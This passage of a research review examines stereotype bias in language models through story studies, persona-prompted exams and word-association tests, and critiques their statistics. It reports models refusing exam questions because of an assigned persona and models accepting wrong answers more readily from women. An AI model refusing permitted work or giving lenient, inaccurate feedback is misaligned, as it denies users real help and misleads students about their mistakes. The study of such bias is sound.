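### How a ratio can exceed a thousand

The study's most striking figure is 1,308.6, for Latino boys in Claude 2.0's school stories. Shieh and colleagues calculated it with a stricter version of the ratio, which looks at one gender at a time. They calculated the ratio for all names with more than a 1 percent likelihood of being Latino, repeated this for names above 2 percent, 3 percent and so on up to 100, and reported the median. At high thresholds only names like Juan (86.9 percent Latino) are left, so a few names can largely determine the median.

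A ratio this high also depends on a very small number in the denominator. The following counts are invented, for a single model that writes 15,000 mentoring stories with one struggling student and one star in each:

| Group | Struggling students | Stars | Ratio | Difference as a share of stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,300 | 1 | 1,300 | 8.7 percentage points |
| B | 1,300 | 5 | 260 | 8.6 points |
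| C | 1,300 | 13 | 100 | 8.6 points |
| D | 6,000 | 3,000 | 2 | 20 points |

Groups A and C differ by only 12 stories out of 15,000, too few for a reader to notice, but the ratio is 13 times as high for A. Group D has the smallest ratio even though it has by far the largest gap in the number of stories. A ratio of 1,300 therefore means that the model almost never wrote about a star student from that group. It doesn't measure how often the group appears as the struggling student.

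Across all models, Juan was the subordinate character in 2,213 stories and the star in 12, a ratio of about 184. Twelve more stories with Juan as the star would have halved that ratio. Shieh and colleagues summarise their results by writing that the models are "hundreds to thousands of times more likely" to omit or subordinate characters from minorities. For ethnicity, only the most extreme subordination ratios are that large. In the stories without a subordinate character, the most under-represented ethnic group was Middle Eastern people in work stories, who appeared at about a fifth of their share of the population.

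But the direction of the result doesn't depend on rare events. Shieh and colleagues calculated the stricter ratio for each combination of model, setting and gender, and found that Asian, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern characters were more often subordinate than dominant in 104 of 120 cases, compared with 1 of 30 for White characters. The count of 13,580 struggling students named Maria is also far too large to be due to chance.

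### Foreign students and female stars

The stories suggest that the models chose Maria partly because of a stereotype that Shieh and colleagues call the "perpetual foreigner". In a Claude 2.0 story, Maria has just moved from Mexico and is struggling in Spanish class, even though Spanish is her first language, and John tutors her until she excels. In a ChatGPT 4 story, Ahmed, a student from Cairo, has trouble with both English and engineering. The stereotype may also explain why the models cast Asian boys as students who need help, even though American stereotypes portray them as good at maths.

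The wording of the prompts may have contributed, because they describe the star student as American but don't specify the struggling student's nationality. This could lead a model to give the two students different nationalities, and a name like Maria or Hiroshi quickly conveys that in a 100-word story. The same applies to a work prompt about an American software developer who mentors a new employee. PaLM 2 made the employee an Indian woman named Priya.

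This can't be the whole explanation, because Latino names were also rare in the stories that had only one character to name, a student who did well. Still, calling both students American, or neither, would show how much of the ratio comes from the prompt and how much from a link between Latino names and low achievement.

The star student was generally female in all 15 subjects, including maths, where the stereotype favours boys. White girls had a subordination ratio of 0.25, so their share of the stars was four times their share of the struggling students. Shieh and colleagues note that the gender results fit American higher education, where women now earn more undergraduate degrees than men.

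In stories set at work, female characters lost this advantage and were mostly subordinate, while White men were dominant in all five models, with a ratio of 0.69. Asian women had the sharpest reversal, from 0.45 at school to 3.75 at work. The pattern was milder for the most common names. At school, Sarah and John were each the star almost twice as often as the struggling student. At work, John had the dominant role more than three times as often as the subordinate one, and Sarah only 1.3 times as often.

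However, the work stories are more about status than ability. Their subordinate characters include a doctor's patient and a social worker's client, roles that don't imply lower intelligence. The school stories are better evidence about competence stereotypes, and in those the models favoured girls.

### Bedtime stories in eight languages

Newer studies use more recent models and more languages. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used three small open models to generate about 350,000 bedtime stories in eight languages. In each prompt, a parent describes the family and asks for a story for a six-year-old girl, boy or child. Another model, Qwen-3-14B, then listed the adjectives describing the main character.

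Qwen-3-8B used more words about intellect in stories for boys, especially in Arabic and Russian. "Wise", "clever" and "thoughtful" were among the words most typical of boys' stories by z-score. Llama-3.1-8B showed a larger difference in words about taking action, which it used more in boys' stories, especially in Japanese and Spanish. Both models used more words about caring and relationships in girls' stories in every language tested.

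The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, showed almost no difference between boys and girls. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its limited vocabulary and generic plots rather than to fairness. This is plausible, because a model that describes every hero as brave and kind would describe boys and girls in much the same way.

These prompts specify the listener's gender, and a story for a boy can have a girl or a fox as its hero. The result therefore reflects what the model treats as suitable for boys as much as what it associates with them. The extracted adjectives are also somewhat noisy. Two annotators checked 800 stories and found that the text clearly or partly supported about 86 percent of the adjectives and other details.

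### StereoTales and the models of early 2026

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study so far. It collected about 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt contains one attribute of the main character, such as "woman", "Muslim" or "low income", a situation, such as playing chess or going to a job interview, and an instruction to reveal details about the character's background. Three small models, two of them also among the 23, then recorded by majority vote 19 attributes from each story, including education and field of work.

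Le Jeune and colleagues counted an association only if it was statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. Lift is the share of a group's characters who have some attribute, divided by the share of all characters who have it. For example, if 5 percent of all characters do administrative work and 12 percent of the women do, the lift is 2.4.

They then asked 247 people in Britain how harmful each association was. By this standard, every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. These are some of the associations that concern education or work:

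| Attribute in the prompt | Attribute the model added | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Arts and creative work | 23 of 23 |
| Christian | Basic education | 12 of 23 |
| Jewish | Business, finance or law | 9 of 23 |
| From sub-Saharan Africa | Science, technology, engineering or maths | 6 of 23 |
| From Oceania | Basic education | 4 of 23 |
| Woman | Administrative work | 3 of 23 |
| From sub-Saharan Africa | Agriculture | 2 of 23 |

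Six models, including two Gemini models and three Qwen models, linked sub-Saharan Africa with science and technology, while two linked it with farming. Post-training that encourages positive portrayals could cause the link with science, or the association could reflect the highly educated Africans who emigrate, but the study tests neither explanation. One of the six, Qwen 3.5 Plus, also gave poor characters an African origin unusually often, so a model can associate the region with science and still show the older stereotype.

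The link between Christians and basic education may stem from where the characters come from. With prompts in English, 37 percent of characters with an identifiable origin came from Latin America, more than from North America. Le Jeune and colleagues think the word "Christian" in English often leads the models to write about a working-class Latin American immigrant. They also report that English stories often portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. This resembles the results for Maria and Juan in the 2023 models, but StereoTales has no pairs of star and struggling students, so it can't show whether that pattern has persisted.

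Gender rarely appears in these results, partly because of the threshold. If 20 percent of male characters worked in science and technology, compared with 10 percent of female characters and 15 percent of all characters, men would be twice as likely as women to have such a job. But the lift for men would be only 1.3, too low for the study to count. None of the 50 associations that people rated most harmful, or the 50 they rated least harmful, connects gender with a level of education. That rules out a very large difference on those lists, but not a moderate one.

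A job or degree also measures status or achievement rather than intelligence, and some of the recorded details are wrong. When the researchers checked 30 stories by hand, the automatically recorded details contradicted their own reading in 13 percent of cases for field of work, 3 percent for education and none for gender.

Models ranked higher on a public leaderboard produced slightly more harmful associations (a correlation of 0.48), and model size made no difference. Asking for a story with "a focus on fairness and objectivity" had no measurable effect. Telling the models not to rely on stereotypes reduced the number of associations found in at least two models from 393 to 327. Harmful associations among these fell from 94 to 81, but that drop was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

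These results contrast with how the same models do on direct tests. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7 percent on BBQ, the question set in which the right answer is often "not enough information", but its stories contain harmful associations. The models can recognise many of these associations as harmful. When Le Jeune and colleagues asked all 23 models to rate them, the average ratings correlated with people's at 0.62. The models rated stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful than people did, and those about education, income and employment as slightly less harmful. These last three attributes were also among those with the most harmful associations in the stories. A developer who relies on a model to check its own stories is therefore likely to miss some of the most common problems.

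## Models told to answer as a woman or as a Black person

In the story experiments, the models decided how able an invented character was. Researchers can also prompt a model to adopt an identity, called a persona, and then give it an exam. For example, they tell the model to answer as a woman and as a man, and compare its marks. The questions and correct answers stay the same, so any difference in marks must come from the persona or from chance.

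Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, ran the best-known test of this kind. They tested GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 2 and the June and November 2023 versions of ChatGPT-3.5. Their 19 personas covered race, gender, religion, disability and politics. Twenty-two of their 24 datasets came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the other two tested programming and reasoning about sport.

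The researchers put the persona in the system prompt, which comes before the user's message and applies to the whole conversation. One version said "You are", followed by a persona such as "an African person", and then "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." Two others told the model to stay true to the identity or role. The researchers then asked the model to answer each question and show its work.

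Most of the results concern the June version of ChatGPT-3.5. For each persona and dataset, Gupta and colleagues averaged nine runs, three with each prompt, and compared the result with the model's accuracy as "a human":

relative drop = (accuracy as "a human" − accuracy as the persona) ÷ accuracy as "a human"

If the model gets 60 percent of questions right when told to answer as a human and 39 percent when told to answer as a religious person, its accuracy drops by 21 percentage points, or 35 percent in relative terms.

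| Persona | Result compared with "a human" |
|---|---|
| Physically disabled | Average drop above 35%, and 64% in world history |
| Religious | Average drop above 35%, and 69% in college chemistry |
| African | Significant drop on 4 of 24 datasets |
| Asian | Drop of almost 20% on some datasets |
| Man, woman, Caucasian | No significant overall drop |

The largest drops in accuracy were for the disability and religion personas. The woman persona had the highest accuracy of all 19, and the stereotype that Asian students are clever did not raise the Asian persona's accuracy. *Bias Runs Deep* opens with an example about Black people and maths, but the persona in the experiment was "an African person", which suggests a place as well as an ethnicity.

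Gupta and colleagues tested the other three models, all available in the same year, with 12 personas, one prompt and a single run. In Llama 2, ten personas scored significantly below "a human", and the man and the non-binary person had very different scores. In the November version of ChatGPT-3.5, at least one pair of race personas and one pair of gender personas differed significantly on 23 of the 24 datasets. In GPT-4-Turbo, only five personas differed significantly from "a human" overall, and none of them concerned race or gender.

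### Refusals and silent errors

Accuracy fell partly because the model sometimes declined to answer and gave the persona as the reason. Told to answer as a physically disabled person, it wrote that it could not do mathematical calculations. Told to answer as an African person, it wrote that it did not know the technical details of virtual memory and that its expertise was in "culture, history, and traditions". Refusals made up 58 percent of the errors for the physically disabled persona and 49 percent for the religious one, but less than 11 percent for personas based on race, gender or politics.

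In the remaining errors, the model worked through the question and got it wrong without citing any limit on the persona's ability. To find out whether these errors also depended on the persona, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas on only the questions that the model had tried to answer as both. Some large gaps remained. In college maths, accuracy was 39 percent lower for the Trump supporter persona than for the Obama supporter persona. That dataset has only 99 questions, and the figure comes from one prompt and one run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

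None of the five pairs in this check concerned race or gender. Refusals were rare for race and gender personas, but they could still explain a small drop in accuracy. If errors rise from 40 to 44 percent of answers and a tenth of those errors are refusals, then refusals make up 4.4 percent of answers, enough to account for the whole rise.

When Gupta and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 directly whether a physically disabled or an able-bodied person is better at maths, it answered that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability. It also rejected the idea that Black people are less skilled at maths. Gupta and colleagues give examples of these answers but no counts. The answer on disability contrasts sharply with the exam results. There was no such contrast for women, because this model's scores did not drop when it was told to answer as a woman.

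### A belief or an act?

Gupta and colleagues interpret the drops as deep-rooted bias beneath "a veneer of fairness". But their prompt told the model to mirror a persona's abilities, which invites it to act. A model that fails a chemistry question while playing a four-year-old, for example, is following instructions. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023) found that models readily act this way. In a simple choice task, models playing people of different ages explored their options in ways that reproduced stages of human development. Models also did better when playing an expert in the relevant subject than when playing an expert in something else.

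Acting is only a partial defence. To play a religious person as bad at chemistry, a model must have learned to connect religion with being bad at chemistry, so the drop is evidence of an association even if the model is only acting. It leaves open whether the model would treat a religious student as less able. A third possibility involves no stereotype at all, because almost any extra text in a prompt can change a model's accuracy. Several controls would help to separate these explanations:

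| Control | Informative result |
|---|---|
| A persona with an irrelevant detail, such as a favourite colour | An equal drop suggests that extra text is the cause |
| A White person or a man | An equal drop suggests that any mention of ethnicity or gender has this effect |
| A Black mathematician | A smaller drop suggests that the model was guessing at missing information about skill |
| Someone else has the persona, and the model judges their work | A lower rating cannot come from the model acting the part |

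Gupta and colleagues' "human" persona scored about the same as no persona, so their instructions alone did not lower accuracy, but "a human" adds no detail that could distract a model. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks after giving them a name or a favourite colour. Depending on the model, these details significantly changed accuracy on 14 to 59 percent of the tasks, and the worst drop was almost 30 percentage points. The test compared the worst of 12 names or six colours with no persona, which makes a drop easier to find, but the average effect was also significantly negative. A gap between "a Black person" and no persona is therefore weak evidence of a stereotype unless it is clearly larger than the gap for "Your favorite color is green."

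The content of a persona affects accuracy. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 ways of saying "helpful assistant" in seven models. In every model, accuracy varied more between the personas than between the paraphrases. On MMLU, average accuracy rose with the persona's level of education, so the models seem to have been playing the role. Male and female personas also scored higher than non-binary and transgender ones, which could reflect a stereotype or the rarer wording of the latter prompts. Averaged over three datasets, the gap between the best and worst personas was 20.8 percentage points in GPT-3.5 and 4.6 in GPT-4.

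### Attempts to remove the effect with prompts

Gupta and colleagues tried adding instructions to the persona prompt for two pairs of personas. These are the average relative drops over four datasets per pair:

| Addition to the prompt | Physically disabled compared with able-bodied | Religious compared with atheist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 53% |
| Don't refuse to answer | 48% | 51% |
| Don't make stereotypical assumptions | 35% | 40% |
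| Treat the role as being as competent as any human | 25% | 59% |
| Give the persona a relevant profession | 6% | 1% |

Their conclusion that the general instructions had little or no effect is slightly too strong, since the instruction about competence nearly halved the gap for disability. But that instruction also widened the gap for religion, so a user could not rely on it.

Changing "a physically disabled person" to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions worked much better. This fits the idea that the model had been guessing the persona's skill from the group label, although a model playing a historian would improve too. The user also has to know in advance what expertise a question needs. Calling the persona only "an expert in the subject" left the gap for disability at 50 percent. Gupta and colleagues did not test any of these instructions on race or gender.

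Luz de Araujo and colleagues later told models that irrelevant attributes should not affect the quality of their answers. This made the largest models, with at least 70 billion parameters, less sensitive to names and colours, but it did not help the smaller ones.

### Does the drop persist in newer models?

Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, tested four newer models on 100 questions from each of 18 MMLU subjects. They compared 720 pairs of personas by sex, ethnicity and type of migrant. Only five pairs differed significantly, whereas chance alone would produce about 36 such differences at a 5 percent threshold. Two remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

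In high school maths, where the stereotypes are familiar, the models gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Model | No persona | Female | Male | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23 | 26 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 26 | 23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33 | 36 | 35 | 34 | 38 | 37 | 36 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 39 | 40 | 43 | 39 | 37 | 42 | 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 Plus | 67 | 67 | 67 | 68 | 67 | 66 | 67 |

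No group consistently scores higher than the others. The Claude 3.5 Haiku result is weak evidence because its score could hardly have dropped before reaching the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Qwen 2.5 Plus's score could have dropped a long way but did not.

The study differs from the 2023 experiment in two ways that could hide an effect. Its prompts only assigned an identity, such as "You are a Hispanic person", without telling the model to mirror that person's abilities. They also required a single-letter answer, which left no room for written reasoning and discouraged refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that how strictly a prompt demands an answer affects refusals under persona prompts. The newer models might therefore still do worse with the original prompts.

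Other recent tests also found small differences between personas. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), the accuracy of frontier models, the most capable available, differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between personas. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, gained 8 to 13 points with every persona, so having any persona mattered more than which one. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) reports that models' style of reasoning was very hard to change by giving them a persona. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested pronouns instead of personas and found that most models, including Claude 4 and GPT-4o, were about equally accurate at maths whichever gender pronouns the problem contained.

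The closest thing to a replication in 2026 was *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026), which used only small open models. It tested 41 personas in 48 settings, which combined different persona prompts, question formats and levels of randomness. The best and worst personas changed from one setting to another, and maths and commonsense questions gave some of the least stable results. Guerra-Solano and Li argue that a gap between personas in a single setting is not enough to show that a model has a particular bias. Their argument weakens the 2023 findings on race and gender that rest on one prompt, including those for Llama 2. It applies less to the drops for disability and religion in ChatGPT-3.5, which were large when averaged over three prompts and came with refusals that named the group.

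Results from one model may also be a poor guide to another. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied opinions and decisions in small open models. They found that patterns learned from one model added little to predictions about another. In one of these models, OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened most persona effects but weakened the effects of gender.

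In the available tests, newer leading models no longer show a systematic drop in accuracy when told to answer as a woman or as a member of an ethnic minority. No one appears to have repeated the full 2023 experiment on the leading models of 2026.

### When someone else has the persona

In a second experiment, Sorokovikova and colleagues gave the model no persona and tested how it judged users' answers. The user stated their sex, answered an MMLU question and asked whether the answer was right. In every case where the difference was significant, the model accepted answers from women more often than from men, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers suggest that flawed post-training may make models more agreeable towards groups that stereotypes usually target. Although this leniency favours women's answers, it can still harm a student who needs to know about a mistake.

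Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, found a similar reversal with one of the 2023 prompts. They had pairs of AI agents discuss graduate-level science questions, starting from different answers. In one example, swapping only the gender labels made the woman's answer 8.4 percent more likely to become the joint one. In further tests that included debates about opinions, agents without a persona tended to be less willing to adopt the views of men and White people. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

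In the third experiment in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, a user stated their sex, ethnicity or migrant status and asked what salary to request for a junior or senior job in Denver. The models often suggested substantially less for women than for men, and less for people of colour and Hispanic people. Differences between personas were significant in 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8 percent). Sorokovikova and colleagues then combined the personas with the highest average suggestions into a "male Asian expatriate" and those with the lowest into a "female Hispanic refugee". The models suggested significantly more for the expatriate in 35 of 40 tests.

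Sorokovikova and colleagues conclude that pay advice reveals bias better than exam scores do. Their count of 111 significant results for pay and two for exam scores exaggerates the difference, because they asked each salary question 30 times, and that many repeats can make even a small gap significant. Salary is also a measure of status, and a model may suggest less for women because it has learned that employers pay them less. That advice could still cost a woman money, even if the model doesn't associate women with lower ability.

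## Asking chat and reasoning models to pair words with groups

Researchers can't run WEAT on closed chat models, so Bai, Wang and colleagues wrote a version of the IAT that a model can answer in text (*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, 2025). They first gave GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time, several existing tests of stated opinions, and it did almost perfectly. It chose "not enough info" for 98 percent of the ambiguous questions in BBQ. In 70 imagined decisions, it said yes to 90.3 percent of the women and 89.5 percent of the men, and to 90.8 percent of the Black people and 89.2 percent of the White people. It nearly always rejected statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

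Bai and colleagues then ran two new tests on eight models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 2, and Alpaca, a small model built on Llama. The tests covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

### The Word Association Test

In the science version of the Word Association Test, the prompt lists 14 school subjects in random order, seven sciences and seven arts or humanities. It also gives two words for people, such as "boy" and "girl". The model has to write one of these two words next to each subject and add nothing else. The score is:

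score = share of sciences paired with the male word + share of humanities paired with the female word − 1

The score is 1 if every pairing matches the stereotype and −1 if every pairing goes against it. A model that writes "girl" next to all 14 subjects scores 0/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 0, so a general preference for one word doesn't count as a stereotype.

In one response, GPT-4 paired "boy" with five of the seven science terms (physics, astronomy, engineering, maths and geology) and "girl" with biology and chemistry. It paired "girl" with five of the seven humanities terms (English, humanities, music, arts and literature) and "boy" with philosophy and history. The score is therefore 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43. Bai and colleagues describe this as GPT-4 being "250% more likely" to associate science with boys, but five is 2.5 times two, which is 150% more.

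The study's formal equation divides by the number of subjects paired with each person-word, but its worked example divides by the number of subjects in each category. The two methods give the same score when the model uses both words equally often, as GPT-4 did here. If a model paired only physics with "boy" and the other 13 subjects with "girl", the example's method would give 1/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 0.14, and the equation would give 1/1 + 7/13 − 1 = 0.54. Scores are therefore hard to interpret when a model uses one word much more often than the other.

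### The Relative Decision Test

An association in a word list might never affect anyone, so Bai and colleagues also wrote a decision task for each stereotype. In the science version of their Relative Decision Test, the model writes short profiles of two relatives, such as an uncle and a daughter, who plan to take online classes. It then recommends physics for one and history for the other. The score is the share of decisions that match the stereotype, so an unbiased model scores about 50 percent.

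The model bases its decision on profiles it has just made up. In one response, GPT-4 recommended physics for the uncle because of his "good mathematical skills" and history for the daughter because of her interest in literature. The advice is sensible given those profiles. The stereotype entered earlier, when GPT-4 chose which of them was good at maths, much as it did in the experiments with invented stories.

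### Which of the tests concern competence?

None of the 21 word lists contrasts intelligence with stupidity. These are the tests closest to competence, with one test of race for comparison:

| Groups | Words to pair | Decision | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Sciences or humanities | Who takes which class | Academic field |
| Men and women | "Confident", "strong" or "timid", "weak" | Who leads and who supports | Assertiveness and status |
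| Men and women | "Office", "salary" or "home", "wedding" | Who runs which workshop | Social role |
| White people and four ethnic minorities | "Love", "wonderful" or "hate", "awful" | Who applies for which job | Liking in the words, mostly status in the jobs |
| "White" and "black" | "Marvelous" or "horrible" | Which child draws which word | Liking |

The study's most extreme results do not concern competence. GPT-4 scored 0.998 for pairing "white" with pleasant words and "black" with unpleasant ones. This is strong evidence that the model links the two words with good and bad feeling, but the test does not measure associations with skill.

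The job decisions come closer to measuring stereotypes about skill, but their scoring can be misleading. In the supplement, Bai and colleagues list programmers and data analysts among the lower-status jobs, with secretaries and clerical workers. The higher-status jobs include executives and managers, but also sales representatives. If a model recommends an Asian candidate for programming and a White candidate for sales, the decision counts as discriminatory, even though programming arguably takes more technical skill. Bai and colleagues chose these jobs partly because the stereotype of Asian Americans as competent but cold can keep them out of management. A high discrimination score for Asian candidates may therefore reflect a stereotype that they are technically able.

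A test about English learners has a similar problem. A decision counts as discriminatory if the model invites the student who is still learning English to an event like a conference and the other student to an event like a party. The models did this 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

### What the models did

Bai and colleagues ran each test 50 times per model with each of four versions of the prompt. These are the results for science and power with the main version:

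| Model | Science: association | Science: decisions | Power: association | Power: decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.68 | 76% | 0.16 | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.28 | 84% | 0.05 | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.59 | 70% | 0.58 | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.55 | 70% | 0.77 | 70% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.22 | 68% | 0.24 | 52% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.07 | 70% | 0.22 | 60% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.03 | 52% | 0.08 | 74% |
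| Alpaca 7B | 0.01 | 43% | 0.00 | 58% |

The link between men and science is clear in the five largest models. Bai and colleagues write that it appeared in all eight models "without exception", but no version of the prompt produced a statistically significant result in every model. GPT-4's scores also varied widely across the four versions of the prompt, from 0.37 to 0.79 for science and from 0.16 to 0.56 for power.

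Each percentage in the table comes from at most 50 decisions and has a margin of error of around 13 points, so small differences between models could be due to chance. Larger models tended to have stronger associations, but their decisions were not more stereotyped. Llama 2 13B showed almost no association between men and science, yet 70 percent of its decisions about classes matched the stereotype.

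Averaged over the eight models, the link between ethnic minorities' names and unpleasant words was about zero or slightly reversed. But the models gave the lower-status job to the minority candidate in 72 to 78 percent of the job decisions. In this round of testing, Bai and colleagues indicated ethnicity in the job decisions with a strong accent, such as an African or English one, and they report similar results when they used names instead. The results do not contradict each other, because the word test measured liking and the job test mostly measured status. Someone auditing the models with only the word lists would have missed the pattern in the job decisions.

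An average near zero can also come from extreme answers that cancel out. With one version of the prompt, GPT-4 averaged −0.05 for typically Black surnames, but its scores varied between runs almost as widely as the scale allows. So in most runs it gave nearly all the pleasant words to one surname and nearly all the unpleasant words to the other, but which surname it favoured changed from run to run. One answer printed in the supplement, which on its own would look like strong prejudice against people named Fraser, pairs "Kim" with "pleasant", "great", "love" and "wonderful", and "Fraser" with "unpleasant", "terrible", "awful" and "hate".

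Bai and colleagues also had GPT-4 moderate its own answers, checking for categories such as harassment, hate and violence. It flagged none of the answers about science, careers or power, and they take this as a sign that GPT-4 overlooks subtle bias. But pairing "physics" with "boy" is not harassment, hate or violence. The *StereoTales* experiment showed that models can recognise many harmful stereotypes when asked directly.

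### Knowledge of a stereotype, or use of it?

The main objection to the Word Association Test is that it forces a choice. The prompt contains two labels and a list of words that falls into two obvious categories, and it doesn't allow "neither" as an answer. A model trained to follow instructions may sort the words by the rule the user seems to have in mind, and the stereotype is the best-known rule. A person who rejects the stereotype could fill in the list the same way, just by guessing what the test was about. In that case, the score would measure knowledge of the stereotype and willingness to do the task.

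GPT-4's answers about surnames support part of this objection. The model sorted the words neatly by category even when it had no stable preference for either name. When it sorts this way, a slight leaning toward the stereotype is enough to make it pair nearly all the words stereotypically, so a weak association can produce a score close to 1. But without any leaning, the direction would vary from run to run and the average would be about zero. GPT-4's average of 0.68 for science is therefore good evidence of an association, but a poor measure of its strength.

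Bai and colleagues compared the scores with word vectors, which do not depend on a model following instructions. They couldn't access GPT-4's vectors, so they used those of OpenAI's separate embedding models. The two measures correlated at 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 for averages by stereotype. These correlations suggest that the pairings reflect patterns in the training text, but they don't show whether the model would apply those patterns to a person, because a model would also learn from text what the stereotypes are.

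Their main response to the objection is that the scores predict decisions. In this part of the study, GPT-4 completed a word list, wrote the two profiles and made the decision, all in response to a single prompt. Bai and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to 617 of these responses. The result was:

log-odds of a stereotypical decision = 0.457 + 0.986 × association score

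The equation predicts a stereotypical decision 37 percent of the time at a score of −1, 61 percent at 0, and 81 percent at 1. Each additional point multiplies the odds by 2.68, which Bai and colleagues loosely describe as an increase in the "chance" of discrimination.

The statistical evidence for the relationship is strong, but GPT-4's word pairs were still in its context when it wrote the profiles. The correlation could therefore come partly from the model staying consistent within one response, for instance after pairing "submissive" with Sandra. In one response printed in the supplement, GPT-4 recommends Jason as head of a project and Sandra as supporter, citing Jason's "confidence and dominance" and Sandra's "submissive and obedient qualities", phrases that closely match words from the association test.

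In the main evaluation, the models did the two tasks separately, and the link between them is much less clear. Across the 21 stereotypes, the average association scores and decision scores correlate at about −0.1. Without the four tests on ethnic minorities, in which the words and the jobs measure different things, the correlation is about 0.3, which is too weak to be reliable with only 17 stereotypes. So the association scores do not seem to predict well which stereotypes will affect decisions made in a separate conversation.

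### Recommending one person at a time

The decision test is also a forced choice, since one relative has to take the science class and the other the humanities class. To find out how much this mattered, Bai and colleagues ran a version in which GPT-4 wrote a profile of only one person and answered yes or no to one recommendation. They report the answers on a scale on which 1 means that GPT-4 always said yes:

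| Recommendation | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Take a science class | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Take a humanities class | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Be the leader | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Be the supporter | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Bai and colleagues highlight the 0.91 for women and science as an improvement on the paired test, but they do not discuss the much lower figure for men. Taken at face value, the figures mean that GPT-4 was far more willing to recommend science to women than to men, the reverse of the stereotype. This is hard to believe, because the humanities figures would mean that GPT-4 hardly ever recommended any class to a man. Something in the prompts or the profiles may have caused these results. Small differences within each gender still fit the stereotype, since GPT-4 recommended science slightly more often than humanities to men and slightly less often to women.

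GPT-4 still showed the leadership stereotype without a direct comparison, always supporting men as leaders but not always supporting women. For the higher-status jobs, however, it said yes to every candidate, regardless of ethnicity.

The form of the question can therefore change a model's answer. Software that ranks job applicants compares people, as the paired test does. Marking essays one at a time is closer to the yes-or-no version, so the paired results are weak evidence of how a model will grade students.

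### What happens when a model reasons first

Telling GPT-4 to treat people of all groups equally reduced its average association score from 0.40 to 0.24. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, might also give less stereotyped answers, since people who have time to reflect often express more egalitarian views than their IAT scores would suggest.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this by repeating the Word Association Test for 15 stereotypes with and without reasoning. These are their average scores:

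| Model | Science, without → with reasoning | Power, without → with reasoning | All 15 stereotypes, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → o3 | 0.64 → 0.28 | 0.58 → 0.03 | 0.41 → 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.60 → 0.10 | 0.70 → −0.25 | 0.59 → 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.52 → 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.46 → 0.46 |

Claude Opus 4.1 provides the best evidence that reasoning can reduce the scores, because Apsel and Jones could switch reasoning on and off in the same model. With reasoning on, its link between men and science almost disappeared. Its score for power became negative, meaning it paired words such as "command" and "dominant" more often with women's names. The comparison between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 is weaker evidence, because the two models may differ in more than reasoning.

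Gemini 2.5 Flash also has a switch for reasoning, but turning it on made no significant difference to its results for science or power. Llama 3.3 has no reasoning mode, so Apsel and Jones added "let's think step by step" to the prompt. This was not a real test of reasoning, because the same prompt told the model not to include any additional text, including any written steps. Its scores were almost identical in the two conditions, as one would expect if it did no extra reasoning.

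Apsel and Jones then checked whether reasoning weakens associations in general. They used neutral words that usually appear near pleasant or unpleasant words. For example, people tend to write about restoring peace or health and about causing damage or illness. When Apsel and Jones asked the models to rate such words directly, the ratings of the two kinds did not differ significantly, although with only four words of each kind the comparison could easily miss a difference. Without reasoning, the models tended to pair words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones. Reasoning did not significantly change this in any model.

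This result is also relevant to the objection about forced choice. A model that pairs "cause" with "nightmares" does so because it has learned which words tend to appear together, not because it is biased against the word "cause", and it may pair "boy" with "physics" for the same reason.

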